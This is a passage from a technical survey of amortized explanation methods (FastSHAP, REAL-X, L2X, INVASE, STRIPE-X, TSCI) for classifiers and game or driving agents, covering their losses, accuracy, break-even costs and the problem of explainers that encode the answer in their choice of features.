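A single random subset gives a very noisy gradient, so Jethani and colleagues use 32 to 64 subsets per input on tabular data and draw them in pairs, each subset with its complement. They also compute the loss for all classes at once. More subsets generally made the explainer more accurate, and pairing them helped further.

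The loss can stay above zero even when the scores are exactly right. For the image with the car, the light and the cloud, the average squared error is then 1/6. This minimum varies from input to input and is not known in advance, so the training loss doesn't show how good the explanations are. Measuring that requires computing some Shapley values the slow way and comparing them with the explainer's scores.

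The constraint on the total needs separate treatment, because nothing forces a network's outputs to add up correctly. Without the constraint, the best fit for the braking agent gives the car 0.7, the light 0.7 and the cloud 0.2, although the cloud has no effect on the decision. The total is 1.6 when it should be 1. FastSHAP spreads the difference evenly over the features:

$$\phi_i^{\text{eff}}=\phi_i+\frac1d\Big(v(\text{all})-v(\emptyset)-\sum_j\phi_j\Big).$$

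Here the correction subtracts 0.2 from each score and leaves 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the exact Shapley values. The Shapley kernel treats all features alike, so dropping the constraint shifts every score in the best fit by the same amount, and the correction reverses the shift. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never moves an imperfect explainer's scores further from the Shapley values.

The correction works best as part of training. On census data, the average distance from the true values was 0.050 without any correction, 0.041 with only the finished explainer's output corrected, and 0.023 with the output also corrected during training. FastSHAP omits the correction for images, so a patch that doesn't matter can have a score above zero. A uniform shift in the scores doesn't change the ranking of the patches, though, and the image tests use only the ranking.

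### A surrogate for hidden features

All of this assumes that $v(S)$ is available, but most models can't run on part of an input. One can fill the gaps with fixed values, as CXPlain does, or average the output over many fillings taken from other inputs. FastSHAP's default is to train a surrogate, a second model that receives the input with the hidden features marked as missing. It learns to match the output $f(x)$ that the original model gives for the whole input:

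$$\min_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\big\|\,p_\beta(\cdot\mid x_S)\big)\Big],\qquad\text{with optimum}\quad p_{\beta^*}(y\mid x_S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f_y(x)\mid x_S\big].$$

A perfect surrogate therefore outputs the model's average prediction over all inputs that share the visible features. It takes one run per subset and avoids showing the original model strange, half-erased images.

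The surrogate also changes what the scores measure. Imagine an agent that brakes only for cars and ignores traffic lights. On its road, cars and red lights always appear together, and they appear in half of all images. Given only the red light, a perfect surrogate predicts braking with certainty, because a red light always appears with a car. With everything hidden, it predicts 1/2. The Shapley values are then 1/4 for the car and 1/4 for the light. Deleting features from the agent's own input would instead give the car 1 and the light 0. Jethani and colleagues regard the surrogate's behavior as an advantage because the scores reflect the information each feature carries, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know what the agent responds to.

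FastSHAP does not require a surrogate. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the explainer was about as accurate with fixed or averaged fillings as with the surrogate. The surrogate does need the least access to the model, since its training uses only the model's outputs on complete inputs. A log of an agent's observations and action probabilities would be enough to train it, and the explainer could then train against the surrogate without further access to the agent. But any error in the surrogate becomes an error in the explanations, and training the explainer for longer won't remove it.

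### What the proof guarantees

Jethani and colleagues prove that the explainer with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values, provided its scores have the correct total. The proof assumes unlimited data from the input distribution (or a large enough dataset), perfect optimisation, and a network flexible enough to represent the true scores. A large enough network can approximate the true scores if they vary continuously with the input. They do when a neural surrogate supplies $v$, even if the original model is a set of decision trees whose output changes in jumps.

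The result covers almost all inputs from the training distribution, but no others. For an agent, that distribution comes from recorded play, so the result guarantees nothing about situations the agent never met in the recordings. "Exact" also means exact only for the chosen $v$, so with a surrogate, even a perfect explainer would still credit the traffic light in the example above.

### How accurate is one pass?

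Jethani and colleagues tested the explainer on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features and used KernelSHAP, run to convergence, as the reference. The table gives the number of model evaluations that each per-input method needed to match one pass of FastSHAP on three of these datasets, which cover news articles, a census and company bankruptcies.

| Per-input method | Evaluations per input |
|---|---|
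| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired subsets | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with antithetic pairs | 200–500 |

The antithetic version of permutation sampling pairs each random order with a contrasting one. Paired versions need far fewer evaluations than unpaired ones, so the size of FastSHAP's advantage depends heavily on which method it is compared with. It also depends on the number of features. The census data has only 12, so one can compute its Shapley values exactly from all 4,096 subsets.

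Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images with 196 patches, so Jethani and colleagues instead hid the patches in order of importance, most important first, and tracked how often a classifier still gave its original answer. The area under the resulting curve is the Exclusion AUC, and lower is better. The Inclusion AUC comes from revealing the most important patches first, and higher is better. KernelSHAP-S is KernelSHAP with FastSHAP's surrogate, while plain KernelSHAP fills hidden patches with zeros. GradCAM builds a heat map from the activations and gradients of a late layer. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

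| Method | CIFAR-10 Exclusion | CIFAR-10 Inclusion | Imagenette Exclusion | Imagenette Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S estimate the same Shapley values from the same surrogate. They would agree if both were accurate, so at least one must be noticeably inaccurate, but these measures can't show which. Jethani and colleagues call KernelSHAP-S's high Inclusion AUC surprising, given how noisy its maps look. They favour FastSHAP because it is the only method that does well on both measures, which is a fair conclusion based on those measures alone.

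One problem with the measures is the classifier they use, a separate evaluation model trained to handle missing patches. Every subset of patches was equally likely during training, and with 196 patches, nearly all random subsets contain between 40% and 60% of the image. Both ends of each curve, where almost everything or almost nothing is visible, therefore depend on images unlike those the evaluation model trained on. The evaluation model also closely resembles the surrogate, which may favour the two methods that use a surrogate.

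### The break-even count

Let $T$ be the time it takes to train the explainer, $c$ the time a per-input method takes for one explanation, and $g$ the time the trained explainer takes. Training pays for itself after

$$n^*=\frac{T}{c-g}$$

explanations. On Imagenette, FastSHAP took 146.49 minutes to train and then 0.04 minutes to explain 1,000 images. KernelSHAP needed 1,089.50 minutes for the same 1,000. FastSHAP saves about 1.09 minutes per image, so it breaks even at $146.49/1.0895\approx135$ images. GradCAM needed only 0.30 minutes per 1,000, and the same formula then gives about 563,000 images.

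On CIFAR-10, training took 693.57 minutes. The table applies the formula to both datasets, and the break-even columns count images.

| Method replaced | Imagenette, minutes per 1,000 | Imagenette, break-even | CIFAR-10, minutes per 1,000 | CIFAR-10, break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,089.50 | 135 | 453.69 | 1,529 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 586.12 | 126 | 460.10 | 721 |
| DeepSHAP | 6.01 | 24,500 | 5.39 | 130,000 |
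| SmoothGrad | 1.05 | 145,000 | 1.00 | 722,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 166,000 | 0.91 | 797,000 |
| GradCAM | 0.30 | 563,000 | 0.38 | 2,040,000 |

SmoothGrad averages the classifier's gradient over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients averages it along a path from a blank image to the real one. KernelSHAP-S also needs the surrogate, so its row includes only the extra time to train FastSHAP's explainer.

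FastSHAP's training time very probably covers both the surrogate and the explainer. Jethani and colleagues describe these entries as the time to train the "surrogate and/or explainer models". KernelSHAP-S trains only the surrogate, and its entry is 73.22 minutes on Imagenette, almost exactly half of FastSHAP's, and 362.03 minutes on CIFAR-10, slightly more than half. If FastSHAP's figure covers only the explainer, the break-even against KernelSHAP rises to 202 images on Imagenette and 2,327 on CIFAR-10, which changes little.

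The choice of competitor matters much more. On Imagenette, the same trained explainer needs about 4,000 times as many images to break even against GradCAM as against KernelSHAP. The KernelSHAP timings also look uneven. KernelSHAP took more than twice as long on Imagenette as on CIFAR-10, although both experiments use the same type of network on images of the same size. If it ran at its CIFAR-10 speed on Imagenette, the break-even there would be 323 images instead of 135.

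The formula doesn't account for differences between the explanations that each method produces. GradCAM doesn't estimate Shapley values, and it needs access to gradients and activations. But for an owner with that access, it requires no training and comes within 0.01 of FastSHAP's Exclusion AUC on Imagenette, though it falls 0.05 short on Inclusion AUC. Time per explanation can also matter more than total time. KernelSHAP takes about 65 seconds per image, which is too slow for live use however few explanations are needed, while GradCAM takes about 18 milliseconds and FastSHAP about 2.

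An agent that makes 15 decisions a second makes 135 in nine seconds and 563,000 in about ten and a half hours. The actual break-even point would depend on the size of the agent's network, but an operator who wants every decision explained will reach it soon, while a researcher who only wants to understand twenty unusual moves never will.

### Later estimates

Per-input methods keep improving, and each improvement raises the break-even count. *Verified SHAP* (2026) lists FastSHAP among the current estimators for neural networks, alongside two methods from 2025, LeverageSHAP and TreeMSR. The paper's algorithm computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each Shapley value by dividing the input space into regions where the network is nearly linear. FastSHAP has no comparable guarantee for an individual input.

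Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, report a much higher break-even point than 135. They adapt FastSHAP to neural operators, which are networks that predict physical quantities such as airflow from measurements on a grid. Their explainer accepts any grid, while the original FastSHAP needs the same grid for every input. Counting model evaluations instead of minutes, they find that training the explainer saves computation only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the physical problem and the method replaced. They expect few people outside industry to need that many before the model changes. Each retrained model needs a new explainer and the count restarts, so a fixed agent gives the explainer more time to reach the break-even point.

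Stiller and colleagues also show that a fast gradient method can't replace a trained explainer when the output changes only in jumps. On Burgers' equation, a standard model of fluid flow, with 256 grid points, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.997 with the reference Shapley values, and the trained explainer had 0.985. They then replaced the predicted quantity with a yes-or-no outcome, which was whether the prediction was closer to its original value than to its value on a blank input. This output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero and integrated gradients returned zero everywhere. The trained explainer still reached 0.975, while KernelSHAP reached 0.193 with 1,024 evaluations. An agent's chosen action is the same kind of output, so gradient methods can't explain it directly, though they can explain the action probabilities if those are available.

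*GRAIL* applies FastSHAP's idea to heartbeat signals. It divides each signal into the waves that cardiologists name and scores each wave with Owen values, a form of Shapley value for grouped features. It hides a wave by generating a plausible replacement, which makes the full calculation slow. The appendix reports a median of 12.55 seconds per heartbeat for the full calculation (the main text gives 17.9 seconds) and 0.006 seconds for a network trained with FastSHAP's loss, about 2,000 times faster. A more accurate network takes 0.035 seconds, about 360 times faster than the full calculation. It learns from stored Owen values and takes as part of its input a quick measurement of how the classifier's output changes when parts of the signal are hidden.

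The quality test measures how well the scores correlate with the change in the classifier's output when each wave is replaced. On heartbeats, the correlation is 0.828 for the full calculation and 0.776 for the more accurate network. On synthetic signals that are mostly noise, the correlations are 0.872 and 0.556. The main text gives this last pair as the heartbeat result, but the appendix table lists it under synthetic data. The network trained with FastSHAP's loss failed on the synthetic signals. It scored −0.18, while the full calculation scored 0.62 on the same inputs.

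Training this network on generated replacements, which the test used, instead of spliced-in gaps changed its score by only about 0.01, so that mismatch explains little of the failure. *GRAIL* concludes that the classifier's response to these signals is close to noise, which leaves a single-pass network little stable structure to learn. That is hard to reconcile with the other network's score of 0.556 on the same kind of data. The failed network had trained on only 200 signals with 24 subsets each, and it lacked the measurement of the classifier's reactions. Either could explain the failure.

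The more accurate network learns from 400 to 1,000 signals with fully computed scores. If computing those scores takes as long per signal as an ordinary explanation, the network can't save time over the full calculation until it has explained more than that many heartbeats. It always takes more total time than TS-MULE, a per-input method that needs about 0.02 seconds per heartbeat. The reason to train it would be quality, since TS-MULE scores about 0.65.

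## REAL-X: detecting explainers that encode the answer

FastSHAP trains its surrogate on random subsets of features, so the surrogate learns nothing about how the explainer behaves. Two earlier methods, L2X and INVASE, train the explainer together with a second network, the predictor. Their explainer is a selector, which picks a subset of the features instead of scoring them all, and the predictor has to reproduce the model's output from that subset. The predictor's success is meant to show that the subset contains the features that mattered, but the predictor can also learn to infer the output from which features the selector picked. The features themselves may then be irrelevant.

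### Two networks trained together

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which looks for the $k$ features that carry the most information about the model's output. Computing this exactly would require the model's average output for every possible subset, so L2X uses the predictor $g_\alpha$ as a stand-in and trains both networks on one objective:

$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{X,\zeta}\sum_{y}P_m(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\big(V(\theta,\zeta)\odot X,\,y\big).$$

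Here $P_m(y\mid X)$ is the explained model's probability for output $y$ on the whole input. $V$ is the mask produced by the selector, which has weights $\theta$ and uses random sampling noise $\zeta$. Multiplying the input by $V$ sets the hidden features to zero. L2X only needs to query the explained model on complete inputs.

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of selected features vary from input to input. The selector gives each feature its own probability $f_\beta(x)_j$ of being shown, and each feature shown costs $\lambda$:

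$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim f_\beta(x)}\Big[\log q_\theta\big(y\mid m(x,s)\big)-\log q_\phi(y\mid x)-\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0\Big].$$

The masked input is $m(x,s)$, and $\lVert s\rVert_0$ counts the visible features. The middle term comes from a baseline network that receives the whole input. This term makes training less noisy without changing which selector and predictor are best.

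### A code in the corner pixels

Suppose a game agent moves left when the ball is in the left half of the screen and right when it is in the right half. The ball is on each side half the time. The top-left and top-right pixels belong to a white border that looks the same in every frame, and the agent ignores them.

An L2X selector limited to one pixel could learn to show the top-left pixel whenever the decision is "left" and the top-right pixel whenever it is "right". The predictor learns the code and is always correct, so its average log-probability is 0, the highest possible. With the white pixel's value alone, it could only give each decision a probability of $\tfrac12$, for an average of $\log\tfrac12\approx-0.69$. Showing a pixel of the ball would also score 0, so the ball and the code are equally good under the L2X objective. Under INVASE's objective, a code scores better than the ball,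 because always showing a ball pixel incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per frame, while showing nothing for "left" and one corner pixel for "right" incurs $\lambda/2$ on average.

*Explaining by Removing* points out that L2X's claim to measure information holds only if the predictor outputs the true probability of $y$ given the values of the visible features. The code breaks this condition, because that probability is 1/2 here and the predictor outputs 1.

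Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that this is a general problem. If the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution to an objective like INVASE's never shows more than one feature. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, which gives 785 masks with at most one visible pixel, more than enough to encode ten digits. There are 307,721 masks with at most two visible pixels, enough to encode finely graded probabilities as well.

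They also prove that joint training favours leaving out features that only determine which other features matter. Suppose a driving agent uses the rear camera in reverse gear and the front camera otherwise. The selector can show only the relevant camera, because the predictor can infer the gear from which camera is visible. The explanations then never include the gear, even though it affects every decision.

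### Training the predictor on random subsets

The remedy is to keep the selector's masks out of the predictor's training. EVAL-X, the evaluation model that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains on inputs where each feature is visible with probability 1/2, whatever the input:

$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{Bernoulli}(1/2)}\big[\log q_\eta(y\mid m(x,r))\big].$$

Since the mask $r$ is independent of the answer, the network can learn only from the visible values. In the ball game, the top-left pixel appears equally often with "left" and with "right", so the network predicts 1/2 from that pixel.

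REAL-X applies the same idea to an explainer. Its predictor is trained exactly like EVAL-X, and its selector maximises $\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0$ against that predictor. The two can be trained at the same time, as long as the predictor is never updated on the selector's masks. Training the predictor first works about equally well.

Jethani and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each method, they chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of what a classifier achieved with the whole image. BASE-X is a control that shares REAL-X's optimiser and penalty but trains both networks together.

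| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X showed a single pixel per image, and guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The L2X result is conclusive, because no single pixel identifies a digit 96% of the time. The INVASE result is harder to interpret, because INVASE showed nearly the same pixels for every digit, and a selection that never changes can't signal the digit. Part of INVASE's drop in accuracy may come from EVAL-X, which had little training on small subsets, like the evaluation model in the FastSHAP tests. The test also favours REAL-X, because its selector was trained against a near-copy of the evaluator.

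Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X directly on a problem with only 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 feature subsets. EVAL-X did nearly as well as these models. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was at most 0.027 lower.

In that data, the sign of the eleventh feature decides which of two formulas generates the answer, so the feature always matters. REAL-X always selected it, while the three jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. However, up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

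On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 images, and REAL-X came first with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29. However, the radiologists were judging whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis, not what a particular network relied on.

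### A definition, and the scores it catches out

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the intuition into a formal condition. Let $e(x)$ be the set of features that the explainer selects for input $x$, and let $E_v$ equal 1 when that set is $v$ and 0 otherwise. The explainer encodes if, for explanations that occur with positive probability,

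$$y\ \not\perp\ E_v\ \mid\ x_v=a .$$

In words, someone who already knows that the features in $v$ have the values $a$ would learn more about the answer from hearing that the explainer chose those features. The corner pixels meet this condition, since we can't infer the decision from a white top-left pixel until we hear that the selector picked it. If a selector shows the ball instead, hearing about the selection adds nothing, because the visible ball already determines both the decision and the selection.

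This lets us check which evaluation scores can be misleadingly high for an encoding explainer. Puli and colleagues use an example with three fair coins $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c=1$, the answer matches $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c=0$, it matches $b$ with probability 0.9. An encoding explainer shows only $a$ when $c=1$ and only $b$ when $c=0$, so it hides $c$, which determines which of the two coins the answer tends to match.

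ROAR and FRESH, two established tests, remove the selected features and train a new model on the rest. The worse this model predicts the answer, the better the explanation is supposed to be. Here the remaining features contain no information about the answer because the one coin that mattered is gone, so both tests give the encoding explainer a perfect score. Retraining has another weakness, described in *Don't be fooled* (2023). The new model can learn to infer the answer from the locations of the removed features.

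EVAL-X does better, but not well enough. Its score is the average log-probability of the answer given the visible values, which we can compute exactly for the coins. When only $a$ is visible, the answer matches it with probability $\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.7$. The encoding explainer shows $a$ only when the true probability of a match is 0.9, so it scores $0.9\log0.7+0.1\log0.3\approx-0.44$.

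| Selection | EVAL-X score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, plus whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | −0.33 | no |
| Whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | −0.44 | yes |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | no |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | no |

The selection with the best EVAL-X score does not encode the answer, and Puli and colleagues prove that this is always true. But if the explainer may show only one feature, as designers often require to keep explanations short, the encoding selection scores highest.

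REAL-X has the same weakness, since it optimises nearly the same score. When it could select only one feature, it encoded the answer this way on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation. In a test on cat and dog pictures, where the colour of one patch decided which animal counted, it did so on every image. Independent training therefore removes arbitrary codes like the corner pixels, but it keeps the deciding feature in the explanation only if the explainer can select enough features to include it.

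Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\big].$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information the selection itself adds to the visible values, and it is zero exactly when the explainer does not encode. In the coin example, $I$ is about 0.10 for the encoding explainer, and with $\alpha=20$, the value used in the paper's experiments, its score drops to about −2.5. An explainer that does not encode scores at least −0.69 here, which is the score for random guessing, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

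The proof shows that for any pair of an encoding and a non-encoding explainer, a large enough $\alpha$ ranks the encoding one lower. The required $\alpha$ depends on the pair, so an explainer that encodes the answer only weakly can still outrank a non-encoding one at $\alpha=20$. Both terms in the score also come from trained models, whose errors can make a non-encoding explainer score too low.

The same test detected encoding when Llama 3, a language model, explained its own judgements of film reviews. Each review used one adjective for a day and one for a film, and some reviews ended with a sentence instructing the reader to swap the two. The prompt asked for every word that had influenced the selection. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the closing sentence needed to identify it. Its score was −2.78.

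The newest work, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), returns to joint training but changes the values that replace hidden features. It shows that a fixed replacement value is itself a signal. If hidden features are set to zero, the predictor can learn to treat a zero in the deciding feature as "positive", and the selector then needs to show that feature only when it is negative. On data like that of Jethani and colleagues, the explainer should therefore miss the deciding feature half the time. INVASE found it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, compared with a median of 100% for both REAL-X and *Hide&Seek*.

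*Hide&Seek* fills gaps with random draws from each feature's own distribution, so a filled value looks like any other. It took 5 seconds to train and explain 10,000 inputs, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X. However, its mask replaces only a proportion of each feature. A feature with weight 0.4 counts as unimportant because the cut-off is 0.5, yet the predictor still receives part of its value. On credit card data with strongly correlated features, 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant in the three tasks with a deciding feature.

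### When the predictor is a fixed agent

Keeping the agent fixed doesn't by itself prevent encoding. L2X was designed to explain a fixed model, but according to *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022), the selected features go to a separate predictor trained to mimic that model. The explainer and this predictor can learn to encode the answer in the choice of features, even though the agent doesn't change.

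The alternative is to pass the masked observation to the agent itself. With $\pi$ for the frozen policy, $\hat a$ for its action on the full observation $x$, and $\Phi(x,s)$ for the observation with hidden parts filled in, the selector maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim f_\beta(x)}\big[\log\pi(\hat a\mid\Phi(x,s))-\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0\big].$$

TSCI and VisionMask, covered in the next two sections, train masks through a frozen game agent in a similar way. The frozen agent can't learn that a visible top-left pixel means "left". If the agent ignores the border, a frame that is black except for one corner doesn't help it choose an action, so training doesn't reward the explainer for encoding the answer that way.

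But the selector can still find masks that happen to work. A second agent might play the ball game by comparing the total light in the two halves of the screen. In real frames, the two corner pixels cancel out, so the ball's position determines the move. In a frame that is black except for the top-left pixel, all the light is on the left, so the agent moves left. The corner code works perfectly, although the agent has learned nothing new and the corners never changed a decision in real play. More generally, Jethani and colleagues explain that masked inputs come from a different distribution than the model's training data, so its output on them can be almost anything.

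A fixed filler can also hide a deciding feature without any learning. If the driving agent treats a blank gear indicator as "forward", the selector can omit the indicator from every explanation of forward driving.

Three checks together distinguish these problems. The first shows the agent the visible part with everything else blacked out, and the second fills in the rest from real frames that match the visible part. Both record how often the agent repeats its original action. The third uses an EVAL-X model to predict that action. This model must train on the agent's own actions, because if it trained on correct answers, it would explain the data instead of the agent. Puli and colleagues stress this distinction. In the ball game, the checks would give these results:

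| Visible part | Rest black | Rest from matching frames | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pixel, agent ignores the border | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Corner pixel, agent compares light | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Ball's shadow, agent ignores shadows | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Ball, either agent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A code shared only by a selector and its predictor fails when the agent replaces the predictor. A mask that exploits an unfamiliar input passes that check but fails when the surroundings are realistic. EVAL-X rejects both, but its score doesn't distinguish them. It accepts the shadow, just as FastSHAP's surrogate credits a red light that always appears with a car. Only the black filler exposes this error.

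Producing matching frames is the hard part in practice. Drawing each pixel independently, as *Hide&Seek* does with its features, would turn a game screen into static, which is as unfamiliar as a black frame. Pasting in parts of another frame could put two balls on the screen. A generative model could supply plausible surroundings, but its errors would affect the result. An easier substitute is to repeat the first check with several fillers, such as a blur, noise and a flat colour, and distrust any mask that works with only one of them. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that such tests are highly sensitive to how they remove features, so a sound mask may also fail under one filler.

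## TSCI: causal masks for Atari agents

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an explainer called SSINet for agents that play Atari games or steer a simulated car. SSINet sends its masked frames to the agent itself, so it doesn't need a second network to evaluate them. A year later, most of the same group published TSCI (Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretation), which keeps SSINet's basic design and adds a definition of what it means for part of the screen to cause a sequence of actions.

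### SSINet, the predecessor

SSINet takes the agent's current state $s$, which in Atari is a stack of the last four frames, and outputs a mask $m(s)$ with a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel position. Multiplying the frames by the mask darkens everything with a low weight. With $\pi$ for the frozen policy, training minimises

$$\sum_i \tfrac12\,\big\lVert \pi(m(s_i)\odot s_i)-\pi(s_i)\big\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert m(s_i)\rVert_1 .$$

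The first term is small when the agent acts the same on the masked frames as on the originals. The second is small when the mask keeps little. The agent generated 50,000 state-action pairs for training by playing, so nobody had to label any images.

TSCI deletes pixels as Shi and colleagues did, by multiplying them by weights that darken them. This method is imperfect because a black pixel stays black whatever its weight, so the penalty pushes that weight to zero even if the agent relies on the pixel. In Tennis, a relevant feature is black, so Shi and colleagues had to add a small value to every pixel before masking.

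The agent often did better with masked images than with the originals. In Duckietown, a simulator for small self-driving cars, the car scored higher with masked images on nine of ten maps. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mask keeps what is relevant to the task and filters out the rest. That may be true, but things irrelevant to the task can still influence the agent. If hiding the background improves the driving, the background was affecting it, and a mask that omits the background leaves out part of the reason for the agent's mistakes. The first term of the loss penalises such changes in behaviour, but the sparsity penalty can outweigh small differences in single frames, and these add up over a whole drive.

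Shi and colleagues' explanation of failures is similarly ambiguous. On two of the harder maps, the car got stuck at a bend between grass and a lake, and the mask drifted from the white edge line to the lake and the grass. They blame the failure on this "attention shift". However, the training scene was the simplest map, which has no lake, so the explainer was also working outside its training data, and the mask may have drifted even if the agent's attention did not. One of the two maps is the only one of the ten on which the car did worse with the mask than without it, as we would expect if the mask was wrong there.

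### Removing the unknown best action

TSCI starts from Granger's idea that a cause helps predict its effects. Let $X_t$ be the state at step $t$, and let $X_t^{\setminus S}$ be the same state without the features in the set $S$. Let $a_t^*$ be the best possible action and $d$ a distance between actions. Shi and colleagues measure the contribution of $S$ to a run of play by how much worse the agent's actions become without it:

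$$\Delta\varepsilon(S)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\Big[d\big(a_t^*,\pi(X_t^{\setminus S})\big)-d\big(a_t^*,\pi(X_t)\big)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The full formula also has an optional term that compares the agent's estimates of future reward in the same way. A set of features is a cause of the actions if $\Delta\varepsilon(S)>0$. The goal is a set $C$ in which every part counts:

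$$\Delta\varepsilon(S)>0\quad\text{for every non-empty } S\subseteq C .$$

Nobody knows the best action for an arbitrary Atari frame, so nobody can compute these sums. Shi and colleagues get around this by looking for features to discard instead. A set $N$ is safe to discard if $\Delta\varepsilon(N)\le 0$, meaning that the agent's actions are no worse without it. Write $X_t^{K}$ for what remains after discarding $N$. If $d$ obeys the triangle inequality, going straight from one action to another is never longer than going through a third:

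$$d\big(a_t^*,\pi(X_t^{K})\big)\ \le\ d\big(a_t^*,\pi(X_t)\big)+d\big(\pi(X_t),\pi(X_t^{K})\big).$$

Subtracting the first term on the right from both sides and adding up the steps gives

$$\Delta\varepsilon(N)\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,d\big(\pi(X_t^{K}),\pi(X_t)\big).$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the best action. It contains only the distance between the agent's outputs with and without the discarded features, which anyone who can run the agent can calculate. If this distance is zero, the agent acts exactly as before and $N$ is safe to discard.

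The step only works with a true distance. SSINet's squared difference isn't one, because the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 sum to only 2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't a true distance either. TSCI therefore uses Euclidean distance for continuous actions such as steering, and the Wasserstein distance for a choice among buttons. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

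### What the substitution changes

Suppose the best policy is to brake with probability 1, and the agent brakes with probability 0.9. Hiding part of the image lowers this to 0.7. The error rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the agent's output also moves by 0.2, so the definition and the substitute agree. Now suppose hiding another part, perhaps a billboard, raises the probability to 0.95. The agent improves, so $\Delta\varepsilon$ is $-0.05$ and the billboard doesn't count as a cause. But the agent's output still moves by 0.05, so the substitute penalises leaving the billboard out.

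The substitute is better here for explaining the agent. The billboard made the agent hesitate, so an explanation of the hesitation should include the billboard. Under the original definition, a feature matters only if it helps the agent act well, which would exclude the causes of the agent's mistakes.

The more serious cost is that the requirement on every part of $C$ has disappeared. The definition requires each kept feature to matter, whereas the substitute requires only that the kept features together be enough to reproduce the action. Keeping the entire screen would satisfy it perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards discarding pixels. With $g(X_t)$ for the mask and $v$ for the agent's estimate of future reward, the explainer minimises

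$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Big[d\big(\pi(g(X_t)\odot X_t),\pi(X_t)\big)+\alpha\,\big|v(g(X_t)\odot X_t)-v(X_t)\big|\Big]-\beta\sum_t\lVert 1-g(X_t)\rVert_1 .$$

For the agent that brakes for a car or a red light, the definition selects both cues and excludes the clouds if each cue sometimes appears alone during the drive and braking is always right for either.

The trained explainer produces a separate mask for each state. When the traffic light and the car are both visible, either one alone is enough to keep the agent braking, and the last term of the loss favours whichever takes up fewer pixels. That is probably the light, so the user sees the light but not the car, and could easily conclude that the agent ignores cars. Dabkowski and Gal's loss guards against this with a term that TSCI's loss lacks, which penalises a mask if the discarded part still supports the decision.

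The last term also can't restore the requirement that each feature matter, because it penalizes pixels in the mask with a weight set by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too low, irrelevant regions stay in the mask, and if it is too high, the mask loses features with a small but real effect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They warn that the earliest frames, which look faint in their maps, may still be important because the degree of saliency depends on $\beta$.

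The mask weights are also an imperfect measure of importance. A white ball given a weight of 0.3 turns grey, but the agent may still see it perfectly well. The weight then shows how much dimming the agent tolerates, which depends on both the ball's brightness and its importance. In the SSINet paper, Shi and colleagues concede that mask values can't strictly verify importance. They instead retrained the explainer with increasing penalties and watched which regions remained longest. In Duckietown, nearby lane markings remained longer than distant ones, and the inner sides of the lines remained longer than the outer sides.

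### How much of it is temporal?

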